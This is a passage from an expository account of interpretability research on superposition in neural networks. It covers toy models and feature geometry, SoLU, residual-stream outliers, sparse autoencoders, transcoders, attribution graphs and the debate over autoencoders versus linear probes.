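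Olah, with Elhage's help, mapped how a network with one dimension stores two features as their importance and sparsity vary. They fixed one feature's importance at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination. When features are common, the network tends to use its one dimension for the more important feature and not store the other. When features are rare enough, it stores both in opposite directions. Wattenberg calculated the exact losses of the three obvious solutions and found that the best one changes where their loss curves cross. The weights therefore change abruptly between arrangements, which the team calls a phase change.

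In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found places where the best weights shift gradually. He also found a solution the team had missed, in which the network can give both features nearly equal weights of about 0.71 when they are common and important, so each output is roughly the average of the two inputs. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the maps and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions.

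### Fractions of a dimension

The team next gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 dimensions. Elhage noticed that as sparsity rose, the number of dimensions per stored feature did not fall smoothly, but stuck at 1 and then at 1/2. To find out what individual features were doing, Olah defined the dimensionality of a feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A unit-length feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. In a triangle of unit vectors, each has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two, so D = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Elhage and Schiefer found that features cluster at a few such fractions, each with its own shape:

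| Shape | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere spread out as they repel one another. If every stored feature has length 1 and zero bias, minimising interference is a version of the same problem. Larger arrangements often split into small groups at right angles, so features in different groups cannot interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an opposite pair, and their dimensionalities add up to 3.

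Elhage also found that features can jump between these fractions during training, and that the loss drops suddenly when they do. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models might consist of many small drops like these, but they did not test this.

The authors worried that the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their model. Some theory now supports it. The dimensionalities can never add up to more than m, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that when they add up to exactly m, the features must form separate groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace. The proof assumes that networks reach this limit, which trained toy models nearly do.

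These clean shapes also depend on features being independent, which real features are not. In a vision model, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. When Wattenberg and Olah made features always occur together, the networks placed them at right angles if there was room, or side by side if there wasn't. When there was too little space for both, a network merged them and stored roughly their sum. If two features never occurred together, the network tended to point them in opposite directions, where their interference was harmless.

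*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) extends this to toy networks that store which words appear in passages of internet text. Because the words are correlated, interference can help. An active feature adds to the readings of others that are likely to be active too, and ReLU still guards against false positives. The networks form clusters of related words and circular arrangements instead of regular polytopes, especially when training penalises large weights. Researchers have seen such clusters and circles in real language models, so this is good evidence that the polytopes come from the toy data rather than from superposition itself.

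### From directions to neurons

The compressed vector h, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so the results so far don't involve polysemantic neurons. The team therefore also applied ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives each hidden number a distinct role and makes it a neuron.

With ten features and five neurons, the solutions change as features become rarer. When each feature is present at least half the time, every neuron represents one feature. When each is present about 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features keep their own neurons, and the next three share the remaining two. Below about 8%, all five neurons are polysemantic. The team trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. A weakness of this setup is that the hidden ReLU only hinders the network, which bypasses it where possible.

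In Elhage's next experiment, the network had to compute the absolute value of every feature. Features ranged from −1 to 1, and the network no longer had to use the same weights for writing and reading. Two neurons can handle one feature exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20. The team gave the network 100 features, each less important than the last. At a density of 0.3, every neuron handled a single feature. At 0.03, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled the less important features, and at 0.001 all 40 were highly polysemantic. The networks could therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them, though only approximately.

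Elhage worked out how some neurons in one network handle two features. One such neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. When B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. This arrangement favors A's accuracy over B's, because another neuron strongly suppresses B's output whenever A is active, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

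Absolute value is an easy case, because each output depends on only one input. Later theorists studied the logical AND of two features, which is 1 only when both are present. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed deep networks with d neurons per layer that can emulate certain logical circuits about d^1.5 wide.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. A network that can compute any chosen list of M pairwise ANDs needs enough bits in its weights to specify the list, roughly M log M, and n neurons have only about n² weights. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the limit by a little less than four. By contrast, the number of features that n neurons can represent,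 without necessarily computing them, may grow exponentially with n. Counting nearly perpendicular directions therefore greatly overstates what a layer can compute, although the proof covers networks that must handle any task in the class and so does not give an exact limit for one trained network.

### Interference as a weakness

Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Superposition gives attackers a way to build them. If many unrelated features each overlap slightly with a target feature, changing all of them a little at once can change the target's measured value.

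Olah and Olsson tested this in the toy networks by changing inputs by up to 10 per cent of their average length. Vulnerability to these attacks rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks of 80 per cent of the input's length. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, since there are other good explanations.

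*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three tests in toy models and the image classifier ResNet18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that ordinary inputs cause less trouble because they activate few features, whereas an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in natural data.

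### Do real networks do this?

The 2022 experiments show that superposition occurs in small ReLU networks trained on sparse artificial data. The team also conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. Their evidence was that the toy models match some known facts about real networks. Real layers often contain both clear and polysemantic neurons, as the toy layers do. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers detect rarer things and have more polysemantic neurons. The team expected superposition and the mix of neuron types to carry over to real networks, but was much less sure about the geometry and the jumps during training.

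Polysemantic neurons are by themselves weak evidence of superposition, because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues describe two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the features' directions do not overlap. They also review experiments in which networks had room for every feature, but random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there.

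The output layer of a language model is a clearer case. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for its tokens cannot all be perpendicular to each other. This count doesn't show what happens in the middle layers, where nobody has a list of the features.

The toy models also assume that each feature is a single direction. One early test of this came from a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but a linear one could not, which seemed to count against the assumption. Olah suggested that the model might be using a different set of linear features, and Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, found them. The model represents whether a square holds the current player's piece or the opponent's, rather than a black or white one,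 and a linear probe can read that. This is better evidence than a fit to known facts, because the assumption could have failed the test.

Other features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether points that seem to lie between two days on the weekday circle represent something in between or have only shifted because of the preceding text. Even if the circles are real, superposition can still occur, but some of the overlapping objects are then planes rather than lines.

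The team had no firm definition of a feature. They provisionally defined it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. The problem doesn't arise in the toy models, because the features are the inputs.

### Superposition and the size of models

If superposition is common in language models, it may help explain why larger ones are better. Their loss falls predictably as they grow, a pattern called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) retrained the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting a penalty on large weights.

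With little superposition, the network drops the rarer features, and the loss depends on how often those features occur. With strong superposition, it represents all the features, and most of the loss comes from interference. When many vectors are spread through m dimensions, their squared overlap averages about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

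Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token as a feature. Overlaps between the token directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width would cut that part by about 47 per cent.

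The match is close, but it doesn't show that interference causes the scaling law. Wider models are usually deeper too, and the fit doesn't separate the effects of width and depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits width and depth separately for the Pythia models and finds the loss consistent with an inverse relation to each. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but consider its mechanism still unproven.

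The 1/m rule also requires the network to be wide enough. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions but left others out entirely, even though all the features were equally common. As width grew, the stored share rose continuously until every feature had a direction. The loss fell as 1/m only beyond that point. For n features with E active on average, the critical width is proportional to E log(n/E). With their numbers, that expression is about 265, and the critical width is 265 times a constant that depends on how much the feature values vary. Applying the formula to a language model would require knowing how many features the model has and how many are active at once, and nobody has a reliable count of either.

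## Can the overlapping features be separated?

The toy models paper proposed two main ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could train models that have less of it, or train models as usual and then work out which directions the features occupy. The goal of both was a complete list of features, which would support claims about everything a model can do, such as that no deception-related feature feeds into a particular circuit. Elhage's published work was mostly on the first approach. The second produced the best-known results, in papers that do not list him as an author.

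### An activation function that discourages sharing

The neurons in an ordinary MLP layer work independently of one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons in a layer compete. Their activation function, SoLU, is:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x lists the values of all the neurons in the layer, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The softmax weights sum to 1, so a neuron keeps most of its value only if that value is well above the others. Take two inputs of equal length, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The first becomes roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while the second shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost intact, while one spread over many neurons loses most of its strength. This creates an incentive during training to line features up with neurons.

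Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team then added a layer normalisation, a step that rescales the layer's output, and models of up to 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to understand, three of the authors, including Elhage, rated them without knowing which model each came from. A rater looked at about 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly, and had a minute or two to find a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. They rated 60 neurons per model, comparing models with and without SoLU at five sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons passed without SoLU and about 60 per cent passed with it. In the 64-layer models the shares were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons in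 60 that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU doesn't account for all of the improvement.

The gain was most useful in the early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. There they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Near the output, one neuron fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model spell "stragglers".

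But the normalisation that rescued performance also undid part of the effect. It divides the whole vector by its standard deviation, so any factor common to every entry cancels, including the denominator of the softmax:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

If no single neuron dominates, the normalisation after SoLU can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk. One author checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", by sorting about a thousand examples from before and after the normalisation. Afterwards, the neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but it fits the performance results, since SoLU stopped hurting performance once spread-out features could pass through. Elhage and colleagues took this as the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic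 neurons. They also warned that anyone who looked only at the easily interpreted neurons could wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

The team later lost confidence in the rating method too, because a neuron can seem to respond to one thing when judged by its strongest activations and still respond more weakly to many others.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Anthropic's researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but neurons still responded to more than one feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why, using a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token.

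- **The neuron fires only on A.** The model is then certain when A is present, and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- **The neuron fires on A and B.** The model always has to guess between two tokens, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce language models whose neurons each have one meaning, because training minimizes loss, and a neuron that mixes meanings gives a lower loss than a neuron with only one.

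That conclusion may be too strong as a guide to research, since an architecture can be useful without making every neuron represent a single feature. Layers built from sparsely gated linear neurons have since predicted text better than ordinary MLP layers for the same amount of computation, and in a small case study, researchers could read their circuits without using a second network to decode them.

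### Coordinates that should not matter

Elhage's next paper on the subject examined the residual stream. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had found that in large transformers a few of its coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. In theory, though, individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, produces a model that computes the same function. A feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its strength to each of the d coordinates.

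Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They needed a measure that did not depend on an arbitrary cut-off, and Elhage suggested kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction behave like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A few extreme values raise it quickly. If 1,279 coordinates are 1 or −1 in about equal numbers and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 73. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they were randomly rotated.

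The team suspected three causes of the extreme values. One was layer normalisation, which treats coordinates individually to a small extent. The team replaced it with a version that does not, but the extreme values remained.

Numerical precision was a subtler possibility. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage rotated a trained model and found almost no change in its loss. He then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of their residual streams fell to about 3. In the shared-rotation model, however, the extreme values reappeared when he viewed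 the activations in the layers' own coordinates. With independent rotations, only a faint trace remained. The outliers therefore depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, and they grow large only when many layers use the same coordinates.

This suggested that the cause was the third candidate, Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so it treats every entry of a matrix separately. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam by elimination and called this conclusion provisional.

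Direct tests have since supported it. Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm, treats all directions alike. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, Adam pushed the kurtosis more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent it stayed at the bell-curve value, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that in 130-million-parameter models, optimizers that first rotate the weights into learned coordinates reduce the outliers and still learn faster per step than Adam.

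Muon, an optimizer used for some recent large models, is another natural test. It rescales whole directions of a gradient matrix instead of single weights, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with two architectural changes in a 1.4-billion-parameter model and measured an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with more than 1,800 in standard models. Because of the architectural changes, the result doesn't isolate Muon's effect, but it does show that a fairly large model can work without outliers.

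The theory of the residual stream therefore holds, though training can produce patterns that the architecture does not require. Researchers still have to search for the directions that correspond to features.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder does this search automatically. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

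fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The vector eᵢ detects feature *i*, fᵢ is the feature's strength, and dᵢ is its direction, which has length 1. Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c to make L small. The first term of L measures the reconstruction error, and the second increases with the total strength of the features used.

The penalty is necessary because the dictionary has more directions than x has numbers, so there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. Suppose the activations are two-dimensional and the dictionary contains east, north and north-east. The activation (1, 1) can be rebuilt as east plus north, with a total strength of 2, or as north-east alone, with a strength of 1.41. The penalty favours north-east. That is right if the network uses north-east as a feature, but if east and north are separate features that often occur together,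 the autoencoder may invent a feature the network does not have. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. When a single feature has true strength *a*, the loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2.

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. To avoid the flaw in the SoLU ratings, a blinded rater scored features and neurons using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. He was one of the authors and rated only 162 features and neurons, but the gap is very large.

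Some features had no counterpart among the neurons. One responded to Hebrew text, but a search found no neuron whose strongest examples included Hebrew. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently arrived at the same approach as *Towards Monosemanticity*.

It was not clear that this method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million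 tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

### From single prompts to the whole model

A list of features doesn't explain how the model computes one from another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an autoencoder's feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the path from one feature to the next through an MLP layer is hard to follow. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a sparse set of features in between.

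Anthropic's attribution graphs of 2025 extend this to a whole model. The researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders whose features can write to every later layer, add correction terms for whatever the transcoders miss, and freeze the attention patterns for one prompt, as in the 2021 framework. The effect of one feature on another is then the product of an activation and a weight, and the researchers can draw the important effects as a diagram. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model was already representing "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line. The team judged that its graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

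Each graph covers a single prompt because of interference weights, which are described in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025). When features share dimensions, the connections between them overlap too. In the toy model, the effective weights between features are the entries of WᵀW. An ideal network would connect each feature only to itself, so with 100 features in 20 dimensions, 100 of the 10,000 weights would be useful and the other 9,900 would be zero. Superposition makes many of those 9,900 nonzero. These interference weights are as much a part of the network as the useful ones, but they leave its performance unchanged or slightly worse.

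On a single prompt most features are inactive, so most of these weights have no effect. A description of the whole model has to account for all of them. Ignoring the small ones doesn't work, because some real weights are smaller than some accidental ones. Olah and colleagues offer two principled ways to tell them apart. One compares each weight with the value it would have in an ideal network without superposition. The other deletes the weight and checks whether the loss gets worse. Both need far too much computation to apply everywhere, since ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections. Rules that need less computation, such as favouring weights with large average effects, showed promise in toy models.

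The note credits conversations in 2022 with Tristan Hume, Elhage and Catherine Olsson for the early idea that researchers would need to separate the two kinds of weight. It only tentatively discusses whether safety researchers could then ignore the accidental ones. Accidental weights may matter little to a model's goals, but they are a suspected cause of adversarial examples, so researchers who ignore them could miss the weaknesses an attacker would use. The distinction may also be less clear in real models, because interference between correlated features can be helpful.

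### The case against sparse autoencoders

Critics first point out that the autoencoder does not fully reconstruct the activations. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 21 per cent of the amount that deleting the layer would have. The largest dictionary reduced this to 5.5 per cent, but it needed 256 features per neuron. The missing part may consist of many rare features, or of something that a sum of sparse directions cannot express.

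The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their smallest dictionary. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They see this as a change of resolution, in which a small dictionary summarises a larger one. That is reasonable for base64, but they also saw features merge, so a larger dictionary does not simply subdivide a smaller one.

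Results on repeatability are mixed. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random start and found close matches for the clear-cut features they had chosen to study in detail, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 for base64, Hebrew and DNA sequences. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and changed only the autoencoder's random start. Only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. A dictionary of this kind can contain real features, but it can't be the unique list hoped for in the toy models paper.

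The labels can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name describes only the strongest activations, a weakness that also undermined the SoLU ratings.

The most damaging evidence came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. That December it announced a turn to "pragmatic interpretability", which means starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first and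 measuring success on a task. Complete reverse-engineering was no longer the aim. Neel Nanda, the second-listed author of the 2021 framework paper, leads the team.

Defenders reply that a probe can find only what somebody already knows to look for. Nobody at Anthropic was looking for a feature for base64 that encodes text, and the researchers worked out what it was only after the dictionary had isolated it. This is a good reason to keep using autoencoders for exploration, and it is compatible with DeepMind's finding that they are a poor choice for detecting a known concept. Anthropic has kept using them, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new "turn-averaged" version and call autoencoders a valuable tool.

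### Reading activations without a dictionary

Anthropic has also tried methods that need no learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the language model under study. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, up from 30 to 40 per cent at the start of this training.

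The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The team also repeated the rhyming test on Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, adjusted the related words to match, and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction. The rhyme changed about half the time.

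The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and some contain plain errors. Given a text that refers to a dynasty, a description may name a king who is not in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. The method produces readable hypotheses but not separate units whose connections a researcher could trace, so it avoids the problem of superposition rather than solving it.

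*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, again uses directions, but with one for each token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers calculate the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. These directions overlap, and the researchers treat them as a subset of the features in superposition. Only about 25 are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

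This small part strongly influences what the model can report. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the vector for each concept into the part that the token directions capture, typically 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. When they swapped one concept for another using only the small part, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the rest. Each token direction has a readable name, which a learned dictionary cannot provide, but at least nine-tenths of the activation remains unlabelled.
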